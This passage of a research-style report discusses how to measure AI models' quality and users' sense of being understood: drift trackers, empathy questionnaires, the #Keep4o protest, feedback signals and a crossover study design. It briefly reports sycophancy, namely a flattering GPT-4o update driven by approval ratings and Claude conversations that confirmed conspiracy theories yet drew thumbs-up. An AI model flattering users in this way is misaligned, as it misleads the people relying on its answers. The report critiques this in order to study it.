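| Rising expectations | Ratings fall most among people who also use a rival, while scores on fixed tasks stay level |
| Gemini replaced Assistant | Complaints are mostly about voice commands on phones and in cars |
| Self-selected voters and a leading question | A random sample that can also answer "better" gives a much lower figure |

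Google could test several of these using its own records, since it knows which model answered each request. Outsiders can compare users on different plans or test the product repeatedly.

### Trackers that rerun the same tasks

Independent trackers give models the same tasks every day and look for changes. One, AI Stupid Level, tests coding every four hours, and reasoning and tool use once a day. On November 8, 2026, five days after Android Authority published its result, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026) showed none of the three Gemini models it tracks performing below their recent level.

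The tracker uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small shortfalls over time instead of reacting to one bad day. Let $x_i$ be the median score on day $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ the average up to that day, and $\delta$ a small tolerance. The test computes

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(\bar{x}_i - x_i - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_t$ has climbed more than a threshold $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a lasting decline keeps adding to the total. For coding and reasoning, the tracker uses $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.30$, which suggests scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

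With these settings, and ignoring daily noise, a ten-point fall after 30 stable days would set off the alarm on the fourth day. A three-point fall would take about 27 days. Anthropic's length limit lasted only four days, so a three-point fall during that time would have ended without setting off the alarm. A separate hourly check works faster, but only detects falls of 12 points or more.

The tracker might also have missed Claude Code's other problems. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the tests go through each developer's public API, which none of Anthropic's three changes affected. The same limitation applies to Gemini. The tracker's result is evidence against a recent decline on these kinds of task in the models Google offers to programmers, but it provides little evidence about the app, where Google had changed which models people could use.

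The result also covers a limited period. In mid-November, the detectors for Claude Opus 5 had 50 to 52 days of history, because the tracker's records restart whenever its tests change. If the Gemini detectors restarted at the same time, their records began in late September, too late to show whether Gemini had got worse over the summer, when many of the complaints began.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* comes closer to what users experience because it tests the whole agent, including the harness. Each day Brown recorded how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved. Claude Code passed about 54% with Opus 4.6 and about 65% with Opus 4.7, before its results began to fall. The many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro matter less here, because they are equally broken every day and each agent is compared only with its own earlier results.

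Even a tracker of this kind can miss a mistake that arrives with an improvement. Anthropic introduced the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a gain of 11 points could easily have hidden a loss of about three. Daily figures are also noisy. A tracker that ran 50 tasks a day at a pass rate of 54% would have a standard error of seven points, so most of its daily rises and falls would be due to chance.

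Gemini users can run a small test of whether the model has got worse, because their chat histories contain old prompts with the original answers. They could pick 20 old prompts at random, run them again on the same plan, and ask someone else to choose the better answer in each pair without knowing which is new. If the old answer wins at least 15 times, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen only about 4% of the time if the old and new answers were equally good. Random selection matters because people tend to remember the answers that impressed them, and a second attempt at those prompts will usually look disappointing even if the model is as good as ever.

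## Questionnaires and experiments on feeling understood

Users can feel less understood by a model because its manner has changed, even if its answers are as accurate as before. Rerunning old prompts may not reveal this, so researchers have to ask users.

Suppose a user writes, "My sister isn't coming to the wedding. Can you redo the seating plan?" The model interprets the request correctly if it removes the sister and keeps two uncles apart, as the user asked earlier. The user feels understood if they believe the model grasped what they wanted or how they felt. They feel cared for if it seems concerned about them. A reply that opens with sympathy may seem caring, but it misreads a user who is relieved that the sister is staying away. A correct plan with no comment may make one user feel understood and another feel ignored.

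Psychologists who study couples make a similar distinction. *Lightening the Load* (Visserman, 2021) divides perceived responsiveness into understanding (my partner knows my needs and interests), validation (my partner respects how I see myself) and caring (my partner is warm and willing to help).

### What the questionnaires measure

To measure how far users feel understood by a chatbot, researchers can adapt the Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale, which psychologists wrote for couples, or use an instrument made for technology. *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp et al., 2024) presents one for any interactive system, from robots to phone apps. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le et al., 2025) presents another for conversations with language models.

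| Instrument | Sample item | Scoring | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner scale | My partner "really listens to me" | Usually 1 to 9, averaged | People rating their partners |
| PETS | "The system understood my goals" | Sliders from 0 to 100, averaged | Online participants rating recorded scenarios |
| SENSE-7 | The agent recognises my point of view | 1 to 5, for each reply and for the whole conversation | 109 employees of one technology company |

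The partner scale has several versions, with 12 or 18 items. According to the University of Rochester's *Research Measures*, it covers understanding and validation, so it doesn't treat caring as a separate part. Crasta, Rogge and colleagues gave 2,334 people 246 candidate items from 19 existing measures to build a more standardised successor (*Toward an optimized measure of perceived partner responsiveness*, 2021). Their work improves the questions for couples, but it doesn't establish what a high score means when someone rates a chatbot they have used for only ten minutes.

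PETS has six items on emotional responsiveness, such as "The system sympathized with me", and four on understanding and trust. Each item has equal weight, so the total is

$$\text{PETS} = 0.6 \times \text{responsiveness} + 0.4 \times \text{understanding and trust}$$

A chatbot that scores 80 on responsiveness and 30 on understanding gets the same total, 60, as one that scores 40 and 90. Anyone who wants to know whether users felt understood therefore needs to see the two scores separately. Even the understanding score includes the item "I trusted the system", and a user can reasonably distrust a model that understood the question but often makes up facts.

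Schmidmaier and colleagues drew 100 questionnaire items from expert interviews, narrowed them down using ratings from 324 people, and recruited 396 more to validate the resulting scale, PETS. These people rated scenarios they had heard or watched, not their own conversations. In one video, a robot called Bud-E encouraged someone during a board game, while in another an app only recorded the moves. Average PETS scores for the empathic and purely functional systems differed by 2.12 standard deviations, but almost any sensible questionnaire would show a difference between systems this unlike each other. Developers usually have to compare two chatbots that are both polite, and this result doesn't show that PETS can distinguish between them.

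The large contrast also flatters the scale's reliability. When 51 people rated the scenarios again 12 weeks later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.92 for emotional responsiveness and 0.67 for understanding and trust. If everyone saw the same scenario both times, some of that correlation comes simply from the difference between the two kinds of system. With equal groups whose averages differ by $d$ standard deviations, that difference alone produces a correlation of

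$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{1 + (d/2)^2}$$

For responsiveness, $d$ was 2.65, which gives 0.64, and for understanding and trust it was 1.12, which gives 0.24. People's individual opinions were still fairly stable, but less so than one would infer from 0.92. Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues (2025) have since produced a German version in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*.

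SENSE-7 comes closer to daily use. Suh and colleagues had employees bring their own problems to one of four chatbots over about four weeks, and then rate every reply on seven dimensions:

- affective understanding: recognising the user's feelings
- cognitive understanding: grasping the user's perspective and goals
- response appropriateness: knowing when to listen and when to advise
- prosocial expression: showing concern and a wish to help
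- interest: paying attention and asking about the user's experiences
- contextual understanding: considering the user's circumstances
- relational continuity: making use of earlier conversations

Feeling understood and feeling cared for are separate items on the list, but their ratings mostly moved together. Across the 695 conversations, all seven overall ratings rose and fell together so closely that Suh and colleagues averaged them into one score (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.94). Chatbots that are good at one of these things may be good at all of them, or people may form one general impression and repeat it in all seven ratings. People can distinguish between the dimensions, since 8.4% of the replies rated on every dimension were rated good on one and poor on another.

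Some of the complaints describe problems that the average scores don't show. One participant told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming. It apologised and offered three more, and the participant called its empathy "superficial". Another wanted a detailed plan to prepare for a week of backpacking and got one only after four rounds of feedback. The first participant didn't feel understood despite the apology. The second had a more basic problem, because the chatbot hadn't worked out the request.

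Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply scored 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. A single bad reply may spoil a conversation, or users who are already annoyed may be quicker to rate a reply as poor. Users considered empathy relevant to only 46% of replies, so a questionnaire that required an empathy rating for every reply would collect many meaningless ratings.

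Suh and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could predict users' ratings from the transcripts. It chose the right level out of five for 48.7% of the 672 conversations in this test. Always answering "very good" would have been right for 46.7%, because users' ratings averaged out to "very good" in 314 conversations. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the users' ratings (0.37), but far too weakly to replace them.

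### What an AI label does

People can feel differently about the same reply when they are told an AI wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation. Each received a reply written by a person or an AI, with a label that varied independently of the real author and so was sometimes false. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human ones did, but participants felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. Outside raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while human writers were more likely to add practical suggestions.

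*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that again tested whether a reply's label affects how people rate it. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive. The result held across different language models, reply lengths and reply delays. Participants who suspected that the "human" had used AI also gave lower ratings, though nobody had suggested this to them.

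In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the AI label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feelings and care. That makes sense if people think a machine can understand a problem but can't care about it. If "feeling heard" means that the reply addressed the problem, rating the same words lower because of the label is a bias. But the lower rating is justified if the phrase means that a person took the time to listen.

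Users of ChatGPT or Claude know they are talking to an AI, so a study that hides this from participants will probably overestimate how heard users feel in ordinary use. Hiding which of two AI models wrote an answer is less of a problem, because the AI label applies to both.

### Supportive reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show some of their "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think* (January 2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues tested whether the content of this display affects how people see the chatbot. Their results come from 234 people in the US, who each sent the chatbot one message about a habit they wanted to change and one about a difficult feeling.

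One group saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot said it aimed to be empathic and non-judgemental. In a second group's panel, it promised reliable knowledge and expert guidance. A third group saw no panel. GPT-4o then made a short suggestion, using the same instructions for all three groups. It had written the panels separately as statements of good intentions, so they did not show how it reached its answer.

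| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Supportive panel | Expert panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | 49 | 39 | 35 |
| Understanding and trust | 65 | 72 | 62 |

The supportive panel raised ratings of emotional responsiveness by 14 points over no panel, or about half a standard deviation, but didn't reliably raise ratings of understanding and trust. The expert panel raised ratings of understanding and trust by 10 points, but not those of emotional responsiveness. A display can make people feel cared for without making them feel much better understood. Neither panel improved the model's grasp of the problem.

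In Cox and colleagues' study, people who saw a panel also waited five seconds longer than people who saw none, so the wait itself could have affected their ratings. One participant took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their circumstances. The wait can't explain the 10-point difference in responsiveness between the supportive and expert panels, which lasted the same time, but that difference only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.047$). The panels also mentioned details of the user's problem, which is some evidence that the model had at least read the message.

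Part of the rise is accurate reporting. PETS includes items on whether the system "expressed emotions" and "sympathized with me", so people who had just read a sympathetic statement were right to give higher scores. They weren't significantly keener to use the chatbot again, though, and they didn't rate it as more competent. Some found the sympathy patronising, and one complained that the panel had led them to expect a more personal answer than they got.

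### Does the feeling grow with repeated use?

A model can learn little about a user from a single exchange. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent retrieved details from earlier conversations and began each new conversation by referring to the previous one. After every session, the students rated ten statements from 1 to 7, including "I feel that this conversational AI understands me".

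Sumida and colleagues averaged that item with one about whether the AI remembered past conversations and called the result "perceived memory". It did not rise (0.001 points per session). Of the five qualities they measured, only comfort with talking about oneself clearly increased, by 0.08 points per session or about 0.7 over the whole study. Because they report the two memory items only as an average, a rise in how understood the students felt could have been hidden by a fall in how remembered they felt, or the reverse.

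Perceived memory also depended on more than the software. Students who had enjoyed one session more than usual tended to give the agent a higher memory rating after the next. When they rated its memory more highly, they tended to be more comfortable opening up in the next session. These links come from 20 statistical tests on 24 people, of which about one would be expected to be statistically significant by chance. Five were, so they are probably not all due to chance, but any one of them could be.

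One student stopped trying to build a relationship after the agent forgot their cat's name, and from then on treated the sessions as English practice. Such lasting damage may be unusual. Sumida and colleagues counted 24 sharp drops in perceived memory between consecutive sessions, and in 16 of them the rating later returned to its earlier level.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, followed 19 people who used an emotional-support companion for two weeks. In each session, the participant described an event and rated their own mood, and the companion estimated that mood without seeing the rating. After a short conversation, the participant rated how well the companion had understood them. The 1,093 sessions therefore allow a direct comparison between how well participants felt understood and how accurately the companion estimated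 their mood.

Participants' ratings of how well the companion understood them were almost unrelated to the size of its errors in estimating their feelings. The correlation was −0.01 for how pleasant they felt, 0.03 for how energised they felt and 0.10 for how much in control they felt. Participants never saw the numerical estimates. In interviews, they said they felt understood when the companion asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice.

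However, 96% of the understanding ratings were 5 or higher out of 7, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. The design may have contributed to this, because anyone who chose 4 or lower had to write a correction. Participants were doing about four sessions a day, and some could have learned that choosing 5 let them finish sooner. A number on a mood scale is also only one part of understanding someone, since a companion could misjudge how upset a person was but still identify exactly why.

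Participants felt well understood from the start, and their ratings of this rose by only about 0.16 points over the two weeks, which could be chance. Ratings of helpfulness rose more clearly, by about 0.4 points. Their messages got about 4% shorter each day and were more than 40% shorter by the end. Some had learned how little they needed to tell the companion. Another had grown tired of repetitive advice and shared less. Five of the 24 recruits withdrew, so these trends leave out their opinions.

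Memory failures caused problems here too. Nine of the 19 participants said that their corrections didn't last or that they eventually stopped making them. The companion might accept a correction and repeat the mistake two days later, so a rating given right after the correction would count it as a success.

### The #Keep4o protest

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14.

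Two researchers read every post and found that 13% expressed dependence on the model for work, 27% expressed personal attachment, and 6% expressed both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Others mourned it as a friend, sometimes one with a name. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and complained about its personality. These users wrote without being prompted by a questionnaire, and benchmarks don't measure the kind of loss they described.

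The percentages don't measure how common such feelings are among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Lai searched for a hashtag used to make a demand, so people who preferred GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change had little reason to use it. The percentages are shares of posts, and the 381 accounts averaged almost four posts each, so a few very active people could have a large effect on the results. If 40 of the accounts had written 20 posts each, they would have produced more than half of the total. Lai also points out that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

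Attachment to the model was not the only motive for the protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% against 15%), but they did not clearly differ in how often they expressed grief. Some people would presumably have objected to losing any model they paid for. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment increased on Reddit after GPT-4o's release, which makes it less likely that the attachment began with the protest, but the people who wrote those posts were also self-selected.

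### Warmth, accuracy and a way to test both

One objection to these scores is that they reward warmth over accuracy. Cox and colleagues raised scores for emotional responsiveness with a statement of good intentions, and Quan and colleagues found that people felt just as well understood when the companion misjudged their mood as when it judged it correctly. A developer that trained a model to maximise such ratings could get one that sounds concerned but misunderstands users. OpenAI's reliance on users' approval contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update in a similar way.

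Feeling understood can be valuable in itself. Someone who wants to talk about a bad day may not need a solution, and one of Quan and colleagues' participants found suggestions overwhelming at such moments. People's moods also improved slightly more in sessions where they felt better understood, but the correlation was weak ($r = 0.13$), and people who had cheered up may have judged the model more generously. Feeling understood can also have a practical benefit if it makes people willing to explain more, because the model then has more information.

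Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. Someone who wants company comes in large part to feel understood. For a tenant asking whether to sign a lease, that feeling is at best a pleasant extra, and it does harm if it leads them to trust advice about a clause the model has misread. Personal advice is the hard case because people want both to feel understood and to get sound advice. One participant in the companion study said the replies were "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later had doubts about the behaviour the replies had endorsed.

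Developers could measure how often users feel understood when the model has misread them. Along with each answer, the model would write one or two sentences restating what the user asked for and the facts that matter most. The user would read the answer and rate how well the model understood them before seeing the restatement. They would then mark the restatement right or wrong and correct it if necessary.

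Users should rate how well understood they feel before they see the restatement, because seeing it could itself make them feel understood, as Cox and colleagues' panels may have done. Every user should also judge the restatement. Quan and colleagues collected corrections only from people who gave low ratings, so they couldn't count those who felt understood by a companion that had the facts wrong.

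Here are invented results for two models with 200 requests each.

| Restatement and rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, user felt understood | 130 | 155 |
| Right, user did not | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, user felt understood | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, user did not | 10 | 35 |

Both models interpreted 80% of requests correctly, and 80% of each model's users felt understood, so the two would get the same score on an ordinary questionnaire. But when model A misinterpreted a request, 75% of its users still felt understood, compared with 12.5% for model B. Model B's users would usually notice the mistake and could correct it, while model A's users would often act on an answer to the wrong question.

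The 30 cases in which model A was right but the user didn't feel understood need a different fix. The tone may have been cold, or the model may have restated the request correctly but given an answer that didn't address it. Reading those conversations should show which of these happened.

A restatement can pass this check without showing understanding if it is vague or flattering. "You want help with your lease" is too vague to be wrong, and "you want to stand up for yourself" is flattering enough to be hard to reject. The instructions should therefore require specific facts and forbid praise or sympathy. Users who liked the answer may also be lenient about the restatement. For a sample of requests, the developer could ask users to write down what they want before they start, and have someone who hasn't seen the ratings compare those notes with the restatements.

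The check needs more requests when the model is better, because misreadings are rarer. If a model misreads 5% of requests, a developer has to collect about 800 requests to get 40 misreadings. Even then, the estimated share of misreadings in which users felt understood would have a standard error of up to eight percentage points.

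## Combining methods to measure perceived helpfulness in daily use

Few people would keep checking a restatement after every answer. Most products rely instead on signals that require little or no effort from users, such as a thumbs-up, a repeated request or another visit the next day.

| Signal | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after each task | The user's reaction while the task is fresh | The user may not yet know whether the answer was right |
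| Delayed rating | The user's opinion after acting on the answer | Memory fades, and some mistakes never come to light |
| Thumbs up or down | Strong reactions | Very few people click, and flattery earns clicks |
| Repeated request | An answer that missed the point | People also ask again to refine or explore |
| Edits to the output | Work left for the user | A careless user edits nothing |
| Continued use | Overall worth, including convenience | People stay out of habit or because an employer chose the tool |
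| Willingness to switch | Strength of preference | People may not do what they say they would |

### Ratings, at once and later

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a rating out of five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work. About 15,000 people used the agent in 36,000 sessions, but they rated only about 5% of interactions. Rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones, so the ratings probably underrepresent quick, uneventful sessions.

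Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated sessions and found that the low ratings often stemmed from repeated errors, such as failed tests and missing software. Across all rated sessions, ratings were only weakly related to whether the agent saved code to the project's history ($r = 0.10$) or uploaded it to a shared copy ($r = 0.12$). Some useful sessions, such as those that explain an error, produce no code to upload, which would weaken the link.

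A later rating can differ sharply from an immediate one. In an experiment in *RLHS* (2025), 200 people asked a shop's chatbot about products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Some participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, while others used one trained on ratings that took later outcomes into account.

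| Model trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Immediate ratings couldn't tell the two models apart. The later ratings could, because the researchers told buyers exactly what they had bought.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide an even smaller sample than star ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give this kind of feedback. It also cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can make people less satisfied.

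A thumbs-down is often useful as a fault report, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to find Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Users chose whether to rate, so those who didn't may have felt differently, but a developer that trains on these ratings learns only from the users who give them.

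The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* points out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may become rarer and other kinds of conversation may make up more of the feedback. A rising share of thumbs-up would then be poor evidence that any particular kind of answer had improved.

### What users do after an answer

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction with an answer from the user's next message. One ChatGPT user, who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, replied "SHORTER" to an answer they marked as dissatisfying. Another user followed an answer about programming with a single line of code, and GPT-5.1 misread the change of topic as a complaint.

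Search engines have long treated a quick second search as a sign of failure and a long visit to a web page as a sign of success. AI summaries above the search results make both signals harder to interpret. Someone may spend a minute on a page because the summary failed to answer the question, or because it made them curious. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared rules based on such signals with users' ratings of the summaries. A rule based on clicks and repeated searches correlated with the ratings at 0.18, and one based on reading time at 0.29, although both rules also used a score for the summary's quality.

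Edits have a similar problem. A writer may rework a draft heavily because it was bad, or because it was good enough to be worth polishing. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. In a log of edits, such a message would count as a complete success if the person sent the draft unchanged. Chen and colleagues' figures for saved and uploaded code are the closest check here on whether using the output is associated with satisfaction, and the association is weak.

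How much people use a tool is also an ambiguous measure of how helpful they find it. In a randomised comparison, OpenHands users sent 32% fewer messages when the agent ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that users gave up sooner. Fewer messages could also mean that the agent understood requests the first time, but this is less likely because users rated GPT-5 about 8% lower and sessions with it had 16% fewer code uploads. People can also keep using a tool without a measurable benefit, as the METR developers did with Cursor.

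Willingness to switch is the least validated measure, and METR's question about giving up salary was hypothetical. A stronger test is to have people choose between two tools and then give them the one they chose.

### Estimating satisfaction from conversation logs

Since most users never rate anything, developers increasingly use software to estimate their satisfaction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT messages, classified conversations automatically. According to forklightning, a co-author's newsletter, GPT-5 did the classification, and one of the categories was the user's level of satisfaction.

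Anyone who reads a stranger's conversation has to guess what the person wanted. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study's human labellers hardly agreed on the quality of an interaction ($\kappa = 0.13$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored users' satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers then reviewed conversations by hand. But the reviewers were not the users, so a reviewer and the model could agree and both be wrong about how the user felt.

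Comparing the estimates with users' own ratings is a better test. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 6,474 answers that 90 people had rated while planning trips, recipes, gifts or study. The table shows these results alongside those for search summaries and coding agents.

| What users rated | Basis of the estimate | Correlation with users' ratings |
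|---|---|---|
| Search summaries | Clicks and repeated searches | 0.18 |
| Search summaries | Best method, a specially trained language model | 0.46 |
| Coding sessions | Language models reading the whole session | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Coding sessions | A program trained on 15 features of the session | 0.29 |
| Planning conversations | Language models that knew nothing about the user | 0.13 to 0.21 |
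| Planning conversations | A language model with notes on the user's past ratings | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in ratings, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%. Better models could raise some of these correlations. Wang, Guo and colleagues raised their correlation to 0.42 on a subset of 20 users by replacing a small model with GPT-5.4-mini.

The correlation of 0.36 for planning conversations is also less useful than it looks. Reusing the rating that the same person had given a similar earlier answer achieved 0.33 without judging the new answer. Much of the correlation may therefore come from knowing who gives high marks. That helps to predict a rating but not to compare two models for the same person, because a generous rater will tend to give both high marks. The notes did help the model find dissatisfying answers. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend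 their method for screening models before a user study, not as a replacement for one.

Saito and colleagues' results for complaints are similar. Users had marked the preceding answer as dissatisfying for 17.8% of the messages, so a detector that flagged messages at random would be right 17.8% of the time. The best detectors averaged about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%. One detector reached 32% from ChatGPT's answer alone, so including the user's reply helped very little. The data contain only 824 messages, so differences of a percentage point or two are not meaningful.

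*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training a model on the content of users' follow-up messages improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

A developer with a million conversations might accept a weak correlation between a judge's scores and users' ratings, because random errors average out. But a large sample doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one model. If the judge scores long answers higher than users do and this puts the wrong model ahead, more conversations will only make the developer more confident in that result.

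Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by using real ratings to correct the estimates, a method called prediction-powered inference. For each version of the agent, they calculate

$$\bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating, the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average estimates for unrated and rated sessions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the estimates get. Suppose users' ratings average 4.1, and the program estimates 3.9 for the same sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected average is 3.9. A program that is always too harsh does no damage, because the harshness cancels. The method does assume that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike, which is doubtful when users decide for themselves whether to rate.

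Chen and colleagues report that this narrowed their confidence intervals by almost 40%. That is hard to reconcile with the program's accuracy, because with about 20 unrated sessions for every rated one, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow an interval by only about 4%. Narrowing it by 40% would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the program had been trained on some of the ratings it was later used to supplement, which would make it look more accurate than it is on new sessions.

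They also compared ratings with seven coding benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Differences in ratings and differences in benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.18 for this pair of models, and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor. With only seven data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguished from zero, so we can't tell from either figure whether benchmarks predict ratings. Some kinds of task had as few as 35 ratings.

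### A study of two models with hidden names

Ratings go further if every participant judges both models, because each person then serves as their own comparison. Statisticians call this a crossover design. For two models, A and B, it could work like this:

1. Recruit people who use AI for tasks that recur, such as weekly reports, lesson plans or code reviews. Ask them to write down what a good result must contain.
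2. Give everyone the same chat window with the models' names hidden. A random half use A for four weeks and then B for four weeks, and the other half start with B. Both models get the same tools and settings, and each starts with an empty memory.
3. Treat the first week with each model as practice, and leave it out of the main comparison.
4. In each of the other weeks, let the software choose two completed tasks at random. Users rate from 1 to 7 how helpful the model was and how well it understood them.
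5. A week later, show users the same request and answer, ask whether they used the answer and found any errors, and have them repeat both ratings.
6. Have two specialists grade a sample of the work against the user's written requirements, without knowing the model or the ratings.
7. At the end, let users choose which model to keep for another month.

Comparing chatbots on recurring tasks keeps the comparison fair, because users' preferences can depend on what they ask. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 24 people used two chatbots in random order, one that answered directly and one that first asked clarifying questions. By chance, 44 of the 72 questions put to the direct chatbot were open-ended, compared with 35 of 72 for the other. Several participants said that their preference depended on the question, and one thought that swapping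 the questions would have changed the experience a lot.

Helpfulness and understanding need separate questions because a combined score can hide a difference between them, as the questionnaires for feeling understood showed. The specialists need written requirements because people who judge interactions without them may agree very little, as happened with the ChatGPT labellers.

Users' ratings and specialists' grades are most informative together. If A leads in the immediate ratings but not a week later, and the specialists grade both models equally, users probably preferred how A presented its work. If A's lead grows over the week, users may have found mistakes in B's answers. The developer can also check how well two signals, edits and repeated requests, predict the ratings and grades in its own product, and decide whether to trust each one in ordinary logs.

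One week of practice may be too short for a complicated tool. The researchers could instead keep all the ratings and fit the model of ratings over time described earlier, which estimates the effects of novelty and learning separately. This needs more ratings from the first weeks, when opinions change fastest.

### How many people the study needs

The main result is the average difference between each person's ratings of A and B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, the study needs about

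$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. For 0.3 points on the seven-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.2, the answer is 126. If each person used only one model and ratings had the same standard deviation, the study would need 251 people in each group, or 502 in total.

The standard deviation of 1.2 is an assumption, so a small pilot should come first. When Huang and colleagues asked people to compare the two chatbots directly on a five-point scale, the standard deviations ranged from 0.97 to 1.5. At 1.5, the crossover study would need 196 people. The study should also recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If 11% leave, as in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 142 people have to start for 126 to finish.

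Collecting more ratings from each person helps only up to a point. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of people's true preferences between the models, $s$ is the random variation in a single rating and $m$ is the number of ratings per model, then

$$\sigma_d^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{2s^2}{m}$$

With $\tau = 1$, $s = 1.15$ and the six ratings per model in this design, $\sigma_d$ is 1.2. Doubling the number of ratings would cut the required sample from 126 to 107 people, but no number of ratings could bring it below 88, because people differ in how much they prefer one model to the other. If their preferences followed a bell curve around an average lead of 0.3 points for A, 38% of people would prefer B.

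### What can go wrong

Random order removes the effect of general changes over the two months, such as people getting used to the chat window. It doesn't remove carry-over, in which experience with one model changes how people rate the next. If using A first changes B's rating by $c_A$, and using B first changes A's rating by $c_B$, the study will measure

$$\text{true difference} + \frac{c_B - c_A}{2}$$

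If B seems 0.4 points worse after A, and A seems 0.2 points better after B, a true advantage for A of 0.3 points will look like 0.6. Leaving out the first week with the second model should help if this contrast wears off. Researchers can also compare only the first four weeks, before anyone has switched. But with 63 people in each group, that comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more, so it would miss moderate carry-over.

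Experienced users can still recognise a familiar style when the models' names are hidden. It is better to ask participants after each period which model they think they used, and how sure they are, than to rewrite all the answers in one style, which would remove part of what users experience every day. If model A's lead comes mainly from people who thought they recognised it, its reputation may be contributing to that lead.

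A model update during the study could make the result meaningless. If A changes in week five, people who started with A will have rated the old version, and people who started with B will rate the new one. The researchers should use fixed versions of both models and rerun a set of test tasks every day to catch unannounced changes. The result will then apply to those versions in the study's chat window, and may not hold for the developers' own apps.

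Nobody in this study has to work without AI, so it should mostly avoid the problem METR had with developers holding back tasks. Participants could still take their hardest work to a product they trust more. The weekly questions should therefore ask what work they did with other products.

### A private test set

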